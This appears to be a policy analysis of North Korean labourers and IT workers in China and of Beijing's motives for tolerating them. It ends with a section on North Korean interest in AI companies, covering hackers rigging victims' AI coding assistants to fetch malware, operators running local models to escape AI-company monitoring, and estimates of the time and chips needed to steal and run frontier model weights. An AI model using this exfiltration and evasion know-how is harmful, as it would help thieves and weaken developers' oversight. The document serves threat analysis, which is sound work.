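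About 120 North Korean workers at a garment factory in Dandong had to go home on 30 September 2024, according to Daily NK's *China deports 120 North Korean workers, straining ties with Pyongyang* (2024). Korea Daily's *China expels North Korean workers despite signs of improving relations* describes two more cases there, from February 2025. In the first, three people, possibly two workers and a manager, rushed to a hospital in an emergency before telling the police. The police then expelled more than 100 North Koreans from their factory and refused the Chinese owner's appeal. In the second, the police caught one worker walking around the city without permission and expelled everyone at that worker's factory, fewer than 100 people.

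Korea Daily took both cases from Daily NK, whose informants are anonymous, so all of these accounts come from one outlet. If the accounts are accurate, the Dandong police can remove a hundred people at short notice, even when a Chinese employer objects. The police also knew about these workers long before expelling them, because the workers had to notify the police whenever they went out. The workers were expelled for breaking that rule. Their colleagues at other factories were also earning wages in breach of the UN resolution, but could stay as long as they kept out of sight.

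Officials have sometimes enforced the resolution itself. Daily NK reported that a garment factory in Liaoning province applied for visas for roughly 100 North Korean women and that local authorities refused, citing UN sanctions.

### New arrivals

New North Korean workers were still arriving while others left. A source in Hunchun, a border city in Jilin province, said that 500 came by bus on 28 and 29 August 2024 (Korea Daily's *North Korea dispatches 500 workers to China for first time since pandemic*). That was about a month before the 120 garment workers had to leave Dandong. Based on the MSMT's estimates of arrivals and departures, China's North Korean workforce may have shrunk by anywhere from zero to 10,000 people after 2023.

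The pace of arrivals seems to have picked up in 2026. Daily NK reported that roughly 1,000 workers entered through Dandong in five days in April, bound for clothing factories and food and seafood plants in Liaoning. In July its source said around 10,000 more had crossed in about a month, at 500 to 600 a day. Those figures are at least consistent, since 10,000 people would take 17 to 20 days to cross at that rate. The same source expected another 20,000 by early September and said contracts already covered more than 50,000.

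According to Daily NK's July account, companies used to arrange these contracts directly with North Korean trading firms, but they now have to report each group to the local government and get its approval before anyone crosses. Most of the workers enter as "industrial trainees" and go straight to factory jobs. The buses usually cross at about five in the morning, apparently to avoid attention. The source thought the central government probably knew about the arrivals and left them to local officials.

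If this is right, those local governments are approving the workers' entry, which goes further than tolerating them. Calling paid workers trainees does not exempt them from Resolution 2397. However, the July account depends on one anonymous person, who could more easily count buses at the bridge than find out what Beijing had decided. The MSMT also forecast growth, which makes the overall trend more credible than the exact figures.

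Much of the repatriation therefore looks like rotation. Daily NK described a garment factory in Liaoning where about a third of the roughly 300 North Korean workers had gone home by early 2026 and new workers were arriving to replace them. These reports of mass arrivals don't cover IT workers, who may have had a harder time getting in.

### The arrest in Shenyang

On 29 April 2025 Yonhap reported that Chinese authorities had arrested a North Korean IT worker in Shenyang and accused him of stealing military technology. Linggong Kong, a doctoral candidate in political science, wrote in Asia Times that the stolen secrets were about drones and that the man apparently had links to North Korea's main missile development agency. He reportedly belonged to a wider network, and Pyongyang reportedly recalled IT personnel in response.

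According to OODA Loop, Yonhap's sources said an organisation under the Munitions Industry Department had sent the suspect to China. That department also oversees Ryugyong, the IT company whose staff tried to buy drone parts in China, but no public evidence connects him with Ryugyong.

Yonhap did not name its sources, and most later accounts of the arrest seem to go back to its story. CSIS presents the arrest as a fact without giving a source. The MSMT, which includes South Korea and so might have known more, wrote only that the man was "reportedly arrested". Several Chinese websites carried the story, and some later deleted it. Kong thinks its appearance under Chinese censorship implies some official approval, though the deletions could just as well imply the opposite. The arrest probably happened, because Beijing had an easy chance to deny it and did not, but the details about drones and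 a wider network are less certain.

In June 2016 Chinese authorities detained a North Korean citizen in Dandong, in what Kong calls the last similar spy case before 2025.

The Shenyang arrest seems to have made life harder for other IT workers. Greig quotes the MSMT's finding that they faced "stricter and increased surveillance by Chinese authorities", which made it harder for North Korea to send new groups. As of July 2025, they were having trouble entering China. If the Chinese authorities were letting programmers in freely, IT companies would have little reason to disguise them as other workers or to rent a building in Sinuiju.

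The restrictions may not have lasted long. About 100 IT workers reportedly arrived in Dandong that August, shortly before Kim Jong Un travelled to Beijing for a military commemoration on 3 September. The Insider also reported their arrival, but it relied on Daily NK, so it is not a second source.

Greig also mentions several reports of IT workers arrested for alleged espionage. There appears to be no public case of China arresting one for deceiving a foreign employer, stealing foreign data or breaking the UN ban on earning income. Even the workers who fraudulently got jobs with a Chinese hospital network in 2023 do not seem to have faced charges.

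### The notices of 2024

The MSMT says its members have given Beijing "extensive information" on the IT teams since 2024. That year, one member government told China about four delegations: Korea Mangyongdae, Shenyang Geumpungri, the State Informatization Bureau's team and the animation studio in Dalian. About a year later, the MSMT wrote that China "has not indicated that it took any action".

The MSMT did not publish the notices, so it is unclear how much detail China received about each team. It later printed passport numbers for Korea Mangyongdae and bank accounts for Geumpungri, but the member state may not have included all of these details in 2024. There is also little public evidence of what the four teams did after China learned of them. The MSMT reports that North Koreans continued to do animation work in China in 2025, but does not say they were at the Dalian studio.

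The case of Yu Pu Ung, the banker in Shenyang, is stronger. In 2024 a UN member state gave China his physical addresses, passport details and bank accounts, and evidence of transactions that the state believed broke UN sanctions and Chinese law. Yu was still moving money in Shenyang in early 2025. He worked for a bank on the UN sanctions list, so once China accepted the evidence, it had a duty to expel him and freeze the money he controlled.

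China had earlier told the UN Panel of Experts that the Panel's information was too fragmentary. That reply would be much weaker in Yu's case, since the police had an address to visit and the banks had accounts to check. The Chinese authorities might have been watching him to find his contacts, or they might have acted after early 2025. But for at least part of the period after the notice, he remained free to do the work it described.

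China's silence is weaker evidence. The police could have sent members of the four delegations home without telling a foreign government. The MSMT reports that IT workers were among the groups China repatriated in 2024, and some of them may have come from these delegations. Even if Beijing replied to the MSMT, the reply might not have become public. The MSMT's 2026 report printed only replies with new substance, so it would probably have left out a statement that China always fulfils its UN obligations.

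### How other countries responded

By July 2026, nine months after the MSMT published its cyber report, four other countries had taken steps the team considered meaningful. Greig describes what happened in each.

Argentina opened an investigation into Antonia Doroganova and froze some assets. The MSMT had accused her of running more than 20 accounts on the payment platform Payoneer for two North Korean IT workers, mostly in other Argentines' names. Pakistan opened a case against Syeda Aliya Batool Zaidi, who allegedly forged passports, driving licences and university diplomas for IT workers. Its federal investigators also looked into two men accused of helping North Koreans do IT work in Pakistan. American officials said in January 2026 that Pakistan had detained someone.

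These cases were fairly easy for both governments because each involved only a few local suspects, and neither government had to remove a team of North Koreans or offend a neighboring ally. The equivalent in China would be to investigate the people who lend accounts to IT workers, or the factory owner who houses the team near Dandong. There is no public sign that China has done either, although it could question a Chinese citizen about his bank account without identifying any North Koreans.

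Laos is a better comparison, because North Korean IT teams lived there. In July 2026 the Laotian government replied that 19 of the people the MSMT named had entered the country in 2018 and 2019, and that all of them had left by 2025. It also created a national committee to investigate the IT workers and carry out the UN resolutions. Outsiders can check the claims in this reply, which partly match the MSMT's finding that members of the Sangsin team left Laos for China in late 2024, on their way home.

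Enforcement in Laos was flawed, however. The government denied that several of the companies on the MSMT's list existed. When officials watched IT workers in the capital, Vientiane, North Korea moved them to the smaller city of Vang Vieng. The 19 people stayed for years after the UN deadline, and they may have left because their postings were over.

Vietnam's response is harder to judge. The MSMT had reported that someone in Vietnam helped a North Korean turn more than $2 million into cryptocurrency and open an American bank account. Vietnam is on the list of countries that took meaningful steps, but the only measures Greig describes in Vietnam's case are sanctions that the United States imposed in March 2026.

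China has far more North Korean IT workers than any of these countries, so it would need longer to deal with all of them, but that doesn't explain why it couldn't report on four teams or one banker. China's border police have records of who entered and left, and they could draw up a list like the one from Laos without admitting that anyone had broken the rules.

### What China says about the workers

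Chinese officials have promised in general terms to enforce the sanctions. On the day of the 2018 closures, Lu Kang, a foreign ministry spokesman, said China would "seriously punish" anyone who violated the sanctions. Officials have said much less about particular groups of workers. In February 2024, when journalists asked about unrest among North Koreans, the ministry said it was "not aware" of the issue.

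In July 2024 South Korean media reported that China had demanded that all North Korean workers in the country go home because it was unhappy with Pyongyang's closer ties to Russia. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he had "not heard of the situation", told the media not to "write news like novels", and said the two countries had always had a friendly relationship, according to Asia Business Daily's *China dismisses allegations of demanding all North Korean workers' return as "fiction"*.

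This was an odd report for Beijing to dismiss. Demanding that every worker go home would have meant asking North Korea to comply with Resolution 2397, and the MSMT later confirmed that China was sending groups home that year. The spokesman could have taken credit for this, but he treated the story as an attempt to make trouble between China and North Korea. China may therefore enforce the rules more than it admits, and its public denials are not reliable evidence of what its police are doing.

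The ministry was just as guarded about the Shenyang arrest. Its spokesperson told Yonhap that the two countries were "friendly neighbors" with "normal" exchanges of people, and neither confirmed nor denied that the police had detained anyone.

North Korea denounced the MSMT's labour report five days after its publication in September 2026, Hou reported. China, where most of the workers in that report live, appears not to have replied publicly.

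## Why does Beijing let many of them stay?

China has not explained why it lets North Korean IT workers stay, so outsiders have to infer its motives from its actions. Several motives together best explain them. Beijing wants a stable North Korea on good terms with China, employers and officials in the northeast want cheap labour, and China gains little by enforcing sanctions that matter most to the United States. Beijing acts against the workers more readily when they threaten China's security or break its rules.

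Each of the main explanations implies something different about how China should behave:

| Explanation | What should follow if it is true |
|---|---|
| Beijing does not know about the workers or cannot find them | It acts once someone supplies names and addresses |
| Local officials and firms profit while the centre looks away | Enforcement varies by place, and a central order changes it |
| Beijing wants North Korea solvent and stable | It avoids cutting off Pyongyang's income for long |
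| Beijing uses the workers as leverage over Pyongyang | Numbers fall when relations sour and rise when they improve |
| Beijing will not enforce sanctions for Washington's benefit | It ignores foreign complaints but acts when China is the victim |
| Beijing gains something from the operators | Money, stolen data or joint work reaches Chinese agencies |

Outsiders know so little about hacking units in China that most of these tests work only for IT workers and other labourers.

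### Could China find them?

Sherman argues that Beijing must know about the IT workers. A programme that a foreign government runs across a closely watched border is much harder to hide than cybercrime in Russia, where a criminal can pay one local officer to ignore it and Moscow may never find out.

China is good at finding North Koreans who are hiding. Reuters (2024) reviewed more than 100 Chinese government documents and found spending on new deportation centres, extra boat patrols and hundreds of facial-recognition cameras along the border. Police also collect North Koreans' fingerprints, voices and facial data. *North Koreans in China* (2025), by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, describes a banner in the border city of Longjing that offered 2,000 to 20,000 yuan (about $300 to $3,000) for reports of illegal border crossers.

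According to Human Rights Watch, China has forcibly returned at least 406 people to North Korea since 2024, and 1,076 since 2020. The figure of 406 comes from the network of one man, who uses the name Stephen Kim, but Human Rights Watch says it verified many of the cases.

These methods work best against people without papers. A neighbour might report a woman who crossed the river illegally, and a police check would confirm that she had no right to be there. The same check might find nothing wrong with a programmer, who may have a valid passport, a trainee's visa and a registered address. Only his job would raise suspicion, and he does it indoors for clients in other countries. CSIS's *Hidden Enablers* says IT workers use virtual private networks, which encrypt their traffic and send it through a server elsewhere. A Chinese internet provider may notice that someone is using one, but it cannot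 easily see what he is doing.

Still, if a man enters China on a North Korean passport, a trainee's visa hides only his job. The police can find out that a North Korean lives at his address and ask how he supports himself. Foreign governments have also told Beijing where to look. One had supplied the addresses and account numbers of Yu Pu Ung, a banker in Shenyang, so ignorance cannot explain why he was still moving money in early 2025.

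Human Rights Watch lists a 36-year-old "computer hacker" among the overseas workers China sent back in early 2025. China had detained him about a year earlier for trying to escape, not for his work. Human Rights Watch does not say whom he hacked or where, and he may have been an IT worker. Chinese officials may not have known what he did for a living.

Ignorance more plausibly explains why Beijing lets hacking units stay, because no foreign government is publicly known to have given China the address of one. But the Carnegie Endowment (2016) described a Chinese "policy of tolerance toward North Korea's hackers". It hoped the policy might end, since China had endorsed the principle that states should not let hackers use their territory to harm other countries' critical infrastructure. The Wire China's *The Hackers Next Door* (2021) still called China a "critical enabler" that offered hackers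 a base, money launderers and an internet connection. There is much better evidence for the launderers and the connection than for the base.

### Who profits in the northeast?

North Koreans are cheap labour for Chinese factories. In Liaoning most earn about 2,000 to 3,000 yuan a month ($283 to $425), according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea demands wage increase for workers in China*. Employers also save by leaving them out of China's mandatory social insurance. When Pyongyang asked for more money, one umbrella factory in Dandong raised its pay to 4,000 yuan, which suggests strong demand. Oh Gyeong-seob, of the Korea Institute for National Unification in Seoul, told Daily NK that the three northeastern provinces are short of factory labour because so many people have moved away.

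The Lowy Institute cites a report that in September 2026 Chinese brokers were openly advertising North Korean workers on WeChat, China's main messaging app, listing the workers' ages and skills. The authorities censor WeChat closely and could have removed the advertisements.

County and city governments now approve groups of North Korean factory workers, which is consistent with local profit being a motive. But employers don't always get what they want. Dandong police refused a factory owner's appeal in February 2025, and Liaoning officials refused about 100 visas in January 2026, according to Daily NK's *China blocks North Korean worker visas* (2026).

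The explanation is weaker for IT workers. A team of 15 programmers does not ease a labour shortage, and most of its income comes from abroad and goes to Pyongyang. Chinese firms and individuals can still earn money from rent, commissions and lending their bank accounts. AP's *China supported sanctions on North Korea's nuclear program*, from 2023, reports that Chinese companies help IT specialists find work, and Fortune (2025) cites Strider's view that such companies are essential intermediaries. This income gives landlords and companies a reason to keep quiet, but they cannot stop the police from acting.

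One businessman says officials were more directly involved. NK News' *North Korean IT workers are illegally making big money abroad* cites Won Gil Su, an ethnic Korean who ran a small IT company in Yanbian, who said by phone that the Chinese government had "connected" him with North Korean programmers. Some of them were still in China after the 2019 deadline. If he was right, some part of the government was helping to place IT workers. But "the Chinese government" could mean a county office or a ministry, and Won had a reason to shift responsibility for hiring the programmers.

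Other companies seem to have expected officials to object. The firm that disguised its programmers as employees of a trading company was trying to deceive China's foreign ministry, according to Greig.

### A solvent neighbour

A collapse in North Korea could send refugees into China and leave it unclear who controls the country's nuclear weapons. In 2017, Jia Qingguo, a professor at Peking University, urged China to discuss contingency plans for this danger with the United States and South Korea. If China's leaders share his concern, they have a reason not to cut off money that helps keep the North Korean state running.

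China could expel the IT workers without bringing down the government in Pyongyang, so fear of a collapse can't be the whole explanation. If all 1,000 to 1,500 of the workers in China met the quota of $10,000 a month, they would gross $120 million to $180 million a year. The Insider cites UN estimates that imply a North Korean economy of about $15 billion, so this would be about 1 percent of it. Expelling the workers would still offend Pyongyang and cost it foreign currency, and Beijing may think enforcing the rule isn't worth that.

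China has been stricter about some goods than about labour. A source told Daily NK in June 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Pyongyang, that China often blocks exports of production equipment, medical devices and construction machinery. Machinery would help North Korea's economy too, which suggests there are limits to what China will do to support it. But North Korean workers are useful to Chinese factories, and customs officers can find an excavator more easily than they can prove that a trainee earns a wage.

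The workers also help pay for nuclear weapons, which Beijing does not want North Korea to have. Sherman suggests that this could give China an incentive to stop the workers, but it does not seem to have been a strong one lately. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update* (2026) found that China had largely avoided discussing denuclearisation with senior North Koreans and preferred to talk about friendship.

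### What China objects to about sanctions

CGTN's *Ministry of Commerce* (2026) reported that in September 2026 a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson repeated China's long-standing opposition to sanctions without UN authorisation. The spokesperson also rejected secondary sanctions, which punish companies in other countries for dealing with the target. The statement was general, but it would apply to the US Treasury's sanctions on Chinese companies that help North Korean IT workers.

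China's view of the US does not excuse it from UN Resolution 2397, which it voted for. Before his 2026 visit, Xi wrote in North Korea's main newspaper that the two countries should uphold the "international system with the United Nations at its core", according to North Korea Times' *China's President Xi arrives in North Korea on first official visit*. By that standard, China should send the workers home.

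In December 2019, days before the repatriation deadline, China and Russia also circulated a draft resolution that would have ended the requirement to send workers home. They said it would ease hardship for civilians and encourage talks, but the Council did not adopt it. China therefore seems to object to the labour ban itself, as well as to American pressure to enforce it.

The idea that China will not enforce US law for Washington fits much of the record. China reportedly arrested a North Korean IT worker over Chinese military secrets, but there is no public sign that it has punished one for deceiving an American employer. The refusal of visas in Liaoning is an exception, because officials there cited UN sanctions and no Chinese secret was at stake.

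### Leverage and the Russian factor

North Korea signed a mutual defence pact with Russia in June 2024 and later that year sent troops to help it fight Ukraine. Some South Korean observers think Beijing responded by tightening restrictions on North Korean workers in China. In January 2025, the Korea Daily's *China moves to deport North Korean workers as displeasure grows* reported that China had restricted long-term visas and opened an office in Dandong to send home people whose visas had expired. China had also stopped North Koreans from registering companies and frozen the bank accounts of companies already registered. Chinese firms with contracts for hundreds of workers were still waiting for them.

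Some North Korean trade officials reportedly complained that China was "trying to tame Kim Jong-un". If the anonymous sources are right, China can restrict North Korean businesses without announcing it, and will when annoyed.

But even before the pact, China had other reasons to send workers home, such as their expired visas. Reuters reported that in January 2024, workers at textile factories in Helong, near the border, staged violent protests over about $10 million in unpaid wages and held some managers hostage. Human Rights Watch says China returned 108 workers from the city that month. Local police would have wanted to prevent more such protests even if North Korea had not sent soldiers to Russia.

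Experts disagree about how much North Korea's alliance with Russia worries China. Chang (2025) argues that Beijing is not deeply concerned and may even have "masterminded" North Korea's arms sales and troop deployments. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the alliance reduced China's influence, and that Beijing resumed high-level exchanges to win it back. The second view better fits the reports of pressure in 2024 and early 2025, though neither government has confirmed those reports.

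Expelling workers is also a weaker threat when Russia will take them and, as the MSMT found, may pay much better. North Korean trading companies were already considering moving some of their business to Russia. Lim Eul-chul, a professor at Kyungnam University, told the Korea Daily that the crackdown might be evidence that China's leverage had "plummeted".

Threatening IT workers would achieve even less because, unlike garment workers, they don't need a factory and can keep their clients if they move to Vladivostok or Sinuiju.

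### Did worker numbers follow the summits?

Relations improved in September 2025, when Kim Jong Un attended a military parade in Beijing and held his first summit with Xi in more than six years. China's premier, Li Qiang, made a return visit that October (Cha, Lin et al., *Renewed China-DPRK Diplomacy*). Contacts of all kinds appear to have accelerated after the summit (38 North, 2026). Xi then travelled to Pyongyang in June 2026 and called for more "practical cooperation" (Xinhua, *Xi calls on China, DPRK to consolidate trust, boost practical cooperation*, 2026).

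| Date | Relations | Reported movement of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to February 2025 | Strain over North Korean troops in Russia | China limits visas and expels factory workers |
| Late August 2025 | Kim is about to visit Beijing | About 100 IT workers reach Dandong |
| 10–12 October 2025 | Li is in Pyongyang from 9 to 11 October | Groups of 40 to 50 go to seafood plants |
| January 2026 | Contacts have accelerated | Officials in Liaoning refuse about 100 visas |
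| 12–16 April 2026 | Xi's visit is two months away | About 1,000 workers enter through Dandong |
| Mid-June to mid-July 2026 | Xi visited on 8 and 9 June | About 10,000 workers enter through Dandong |

Arrivals seem to have risen as relations improved, but the summits may not have caused the increase. Some workers arrived before each summit, and officials were still refusing visas four months after the first. Factories' need for labour could also have raised arrivals. Nearly all these reports come from Daily NK, and the MSMT's single figure for arrivals up to January 2026 cannot show how many came after Kim's visit.

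Much less is known about the movement of IT workers. The 100 who reportedly reached Dandong arrived days before Kim left for Beijing, so his talks with Xi cannot have led to the decision to send them, though preparations for the visit might have. Daily NK later reported that Pyongyang had ordered the RGB and party departments to set up a "Korea-China Technical Collaboration Center" immediately after the visit, and had then sent advance teams of IT personnel to major Chinese cities. The orders came from North Korea, so the centre's name is not evidence that a Chinese agency takes part. If the report is true, the RGB at least expected better relations to make it easier to work in China.

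### Does China gain from the operators?

Sherman thinks China's behaviour is closer to "condoning and enablement" than to turning a blind eye. He points to North Korea's internet connection through China and to reports that the Chinese government has given North Korea office space for thousands of hackers. The connection is well documented, but it serves all of North Korea, so it is not a sign that Beijing shares in what the hackers steal. The public evidence for the offices is much weaker.

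North Korea also targets China. Bae, in *"4 trillion won" cryptocurrency stolen by North Korea*, cites the MSMT's warning that North Korean hackers steal military, scientific and energy technology from China as well as from South Korea, the United States and Britain. North Korean IT workers also got jobs at a Chinese hospital network by fraud. This may count against the idea that Chinese agencies are working with the operators, but it does not rule out cooperation, because allies do spy on each other. It does give Chinese security agencies a reason to distrust the operators.

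Chinese money launderers clearly profit from North Korean theft, but there appears to be no public evidence that a Chinese state agency has received a share of the money or a copy of stolen data. Beijing might still welcome the trouble North Korea causes American companies. That motive would leave little evidence, because Beijing could act on it by not intervening.

### How the motives fit together

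Beijing may let many North Koreans stay partly to keep good relations with Pyongyang, partly to meet local demand for labour and partly because it is indifferent to American complaints. The central government might set limits on spying, defections and public disorder, and let local governments and companies do business as long as they respect those limits. This would explain why the police can remove all the workers from a factory because one went for a walk, yet let thousands of others stay. North Korea seems to have adapted to the limits. Daily NK reported that the number of state security agents watching workers at one factory in Liaoning had more than tripled.

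China's motive affects what it would take to change its behaviour. If local profit matters most, a firm order from Beijing might be enough, as it was for many joint ventures in January 2018. But Beijing is unlikely to give such an order while relations with Pyongyang are good, if preserving those relations is its main motive. China issued the 2017 closure order when relations were poor, and the Moran Restaurant reopened in Shenyang after they improved. This suggests that relations matter more than local profit, though one restaurant is slight evidence.

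Outsiders cannot tell who in China makes these decisions, or whether anyone has made one about the IT workers. The foreign ministry may never have passed the 2024 notices to the police in Shenyang, or the police may have ignored them. Beijing might also have privately asked Pyongyang to withdraw some workers. Without Chinese documents or a witness from inside the government, outsiders cannot easily distinguish neglect from a deliberate decision to leave the teams alone.

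## Has North Korea gone after AI companies?

North Koreans have applied for jobs at AI companies, and in March 2026 malicious code from an attack that Google and Microsoft blame on North Korea ran in one of OpenAI's automated systems. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of North Korea stealing a frontier model's weights. Such a theft could have happened without becoming public, because copying weights leaves the originals in place. The company may not notice, and it might keep quiet if it did.

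### Job applications

Mandiant lists AI among the sectors that North Korean IT workers target. The most detailed figures come from Okta, an American company whose software manages employees' logins. Conant and Tilley (2025), in *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, linked about 130 identities to more than 6,500 first interviews at over 5,000 companies. They found that interviews at AI companies and at other businesses adding AI to their products increased markedly from mid-2023.

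Okta's researchers think the workers probably sought jobs at AI companies simply because those companies were hiring so many engineers. This fits the workers' need to meet a monthly quota. A campaign to steal models would probably concentrate on the few companies that build frontier models, and on jobs close to the weights. Conant and Tilley do not report such a pattern.

At most 10 percent of the candidates reached a second interview, though Okta is less sure of that figure. Okta also found signs that some had started work at several organisations, but it does not say whether any of these was an AI company.

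A suspected North Korean applied to be a remote "AI architect" at Nisos, a firm that investigates such threats. Nisos eventually uncovered a cell behind 167,000 fake job applications. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* describes several groups of North Korean IT workers who have likely been based in China since 2025. One group applied to more than 1,100 companies, about 41 percent of them in IT and software, a category broad enough to include AI developers.

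There appears to be no public case of a North Korean getting a job at a company that trains frontier models. The nearest documented case is Kejia Wang's laptop scheme, which included the theft of data from a developer of AI-powered equipment. There is no indication that the stolen data included model weights.

A worker who took a job for the pay can still turn to theft when he loses it. Some dismissed workers have threatened to release their former employers' source code. *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (Axios, 2025) also reports that workers have extorted companies that tried to fire them. Model weights would be harder to take than source code, because many programmers need a copy of the code they work on, while a web developer at an AI company may have no access to its weights.

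North Koreans have also targeted job applicants. Lyngaas's *North Korean operatives running fake job portal targeting US AI firms* describes a fake recruitment site that the security firm Validin discovered. The site targeted applicants to major American AI and cryptocurrency companies, and its operators wanted lasting access to the applicants' computers. The researchers thought the operators were after both money and know-how. The site is better evidence of interest in AI companies than North Korean IT workers' job applications are, because the operators chose which companies to imitate.

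### The attack that reached OpenAI

On 31 March 2026 hackers inserted malicious code into Axios, a free software component (unrelated to the news site) that many programs use to exchange data over the web. They had deceived its lead maintainer with a fake web conference, and the infected versions were available for about three hours, according to CPO Magazine. During that time an automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of them.

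The process certifies that OpenAI's Mac applications, including ChatGPT, come from OpenAI. It had access to a digital certificate that the hackers could have used to make a fake application look genuine. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the hackers probably did not get the certificate, but the company replaced it. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm and found no evidence that the attack had compromised user data or OpenAI's systems or intellectual property.

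OpenAI did not say in its statement who was responsible. Google blamed a North Korean group it calls UNC1069, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI revokes macOS app certificate* (2026). Microsoft blamed the same group, which it calls Sapphire Sleet.

OpenAI was probably not the main target, because the hackers infected a component that a huge number of companies use. The group's other known work suggests it wants money. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports Google's finding that a suspected North Korean group had broken into cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe and abused their AI coding assistants. *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (Bureau of AI, 2026) identifies the assistant as Anthropic's Claude Code and the group as UNC1069 again. The hackers changed the assistant's settings so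 that it downloaded malware. They did this on the victims' systems, so it is not evidence that they broke into Anthropic.

Still, the Axios attack shows that North Korean hackers can get code running at a frontier AI company without targeting it specifically. If they realised where their code was running, they might look for something more valuable than a certificate.

### Using, running and stealing models

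There is no public case of North Korea stealing a closed AI model, which would mean copying weights that the developer has kept private. Accounts of North Korea's use of AI often confuse such theft with two other activities. Some North Koreans use commercial services such as ChatGPT, whose owners can monitor users and close their accounts. Some download open models, whose developers have published the weights, and run them on their own computers.

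There is plenty of evidence that North Korean hackers and IT workers use commercial AI services. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) has case studies of IT workers who used its model Claude to get jobs by fraud and of a North Korean malware campaign that the company disrupted. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes how AI helps IT workers invent identities and keep their access to employers' systems at low cost. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) reports that North Korean groups were using AI more by October, though some had adopted it much further than others. Security experts also suspect that the hackers who robbed Binance used AI, but Constantin notes that this is unconfirmed.

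Reports like these mostly cover what people did with a company's service, so they are not the best place to look for evidence of stolen weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does cover distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities, but it doesn't involve obtaining the weights. A company whose weights were stolen might announce it in a separate security notice, like the one OpenAI published after the Axios attack, or tell only the police.

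### Kimsuky's local AI tools

The best evidence that North Korean hackers run models themselves comes from the South Korean security firm Genians. In August 2026 it published an analysis of logs from a server that the RGB's Kimsuky group used to control infected computers. The operators had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs for running AI models locally. The server held key files that Ollama creates on its first launch, so the operators had started it at least once.

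The operators had also set up GPT4All to search a collection of documents and answer questions about them. Hackers who steal thousands of files could use a tool like this to find the valuable ones quickly. Speech-recognition software on the server could turn stolen recordings into searchable text.

But they were still learning. They had saved Korean-language tutorials on AI programming, and Genians found no sign that they had trained or modified a model. They also kept using ChatGPT. One operator typed a question in Korean about turning off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software, ran it through Google Translate and pasted the English version into ChatGPT.

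AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026) cautions that the findings had not been independently verified. The findings also give little evidence of where the operators were. One operator used a Chinese-language version of the office program WPS, which would fit someone living in China, but a North Korean could use the same program in Pyongyang.

Running models locally hides the work from AI companies. In *The Offline Turn*, the pseudonymous commentator cyberwarrior76 (2026) argues that Kimsuky did this in response to two years of account closures and published threat reports. This is plausible, but the operators can't have been very worried about OpenAI's monitoring if they were still asking ChatGPT how to weaken antivirus software. They may instead have wanted to keep stolen documents off other people's servers.

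### Do free models reduce the motive to steal?

Ollama can run Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models, as well as American and French ones. Anyone can download these models for free, and their developers cannot take them back. The models are good enough for much of what Kimsuky seems to want, such as sorting documents and writing convincing emails. An operator who needs something better can often get it through a commercial account under a false name, so North Korea has little reason to steal a model for everyday work.

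North Korean hackers still have a reason to steal closed models, because the strongest ones are ahead of the open models. That lead could matter for difficult work such as finding unknown software flaws, and the developer couldn't monitor how the hackers used a stolen copy. The advantage would shrink as open models improved, so the hackers would have to use the weights fairly soon.

A thief could also try to sell the weights, or threaten to publish them unless the company pays. Free models do less to weaken this motive, since a closed model is valuable to its owner partly because nobody else has it.

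But North Korea has easier ways to make money. Constantin reports that, according to Ari Redbord of the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, North Korea stole roughly as much in one evening in the Binance theft as it had in the previous six years. Hackers can pass stolen cryptocurrency to launderers almost at once, whereas someone with stolen weights has to find a buyer, extort the owner or get enough chips to run the model. TraderTraitor, which steals cryptocurrency, therefore has less reason to go after weights than Kimsuky or Andariel, which steal secrets.

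### How long would it take to copy a model?

If a model's weights consist of one trillion numbers, or parameters, and each takes up one byte, the weights total about one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying them over a connection that carries 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second would take 80,000 seconds, or roughly 22 hours.

| Connection speed | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |
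| 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 1,000 megabits a second | 2.2 hours |

These times assume the connection runs at full speed without interruption. They would double if each parameter took two bytes, which is also common.

The size of a model's weights would not by itself prevent their theft. Anthropic reports that criminals, probably connected with the hacking group ShinyHunters, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. But a transfer that lasts a day gives the victim a chance to notice and stop it, and a company could stretch the copying to weeks or months by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights.

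A thief would need 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights in this example, and more memory to run the model. Kimsuky's server held software for running models on graphics chips, but that does not show that the group has enough chips for a model of this size.

### Where a theft could touch China

Parts of such a theft could take place in China even if the hackers and the AI company were both elsewhere.

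| Part of the theft | Possible connection with China | Evidence from earlier operations |
|---|---|---|
| People | An IT worker or hacker works from a city such as Shenyang | Strong for IT workers, weaker and older for hackers |
| Identities | The thief uses a Chinese citizen's name, phone number or account | IT workers in Dandong have used all three |
| Network route | The files cross a Chinese company's network | North Korea gets much of its internet access through China |
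| Storage | A copy sits on a rented server in China | No public case involving model weights |
| Computers | The thief uses chips in a Chinese data centre | No public case involving stolen weights |

China could identify the people and accounts involved more easily than the stolen model weights. A person has an address, and a phone number or bank account has a registered owner. A network company might notice an unusually large transfer to North Korea, but if the files were encrypted, it could not tell that they were model weights. A server's owner could delete the files on it, but the thief might already have another copy.

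The computers would be harder to hide if the thief wanted to run a large model for a long time, because the chips need electricity and cooling, and someone has to own or rent them. A data centre would have a record of the customer, although the name could be false and the operator might not know which model was running.

A theft might also avoid China altogether. North Korea has an internet connection through Russia, so a hacker in Pyongyang could use it to copy the weights, store them in a third country and rent computers there.

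## Would Beijing police the theft of AI model weights?

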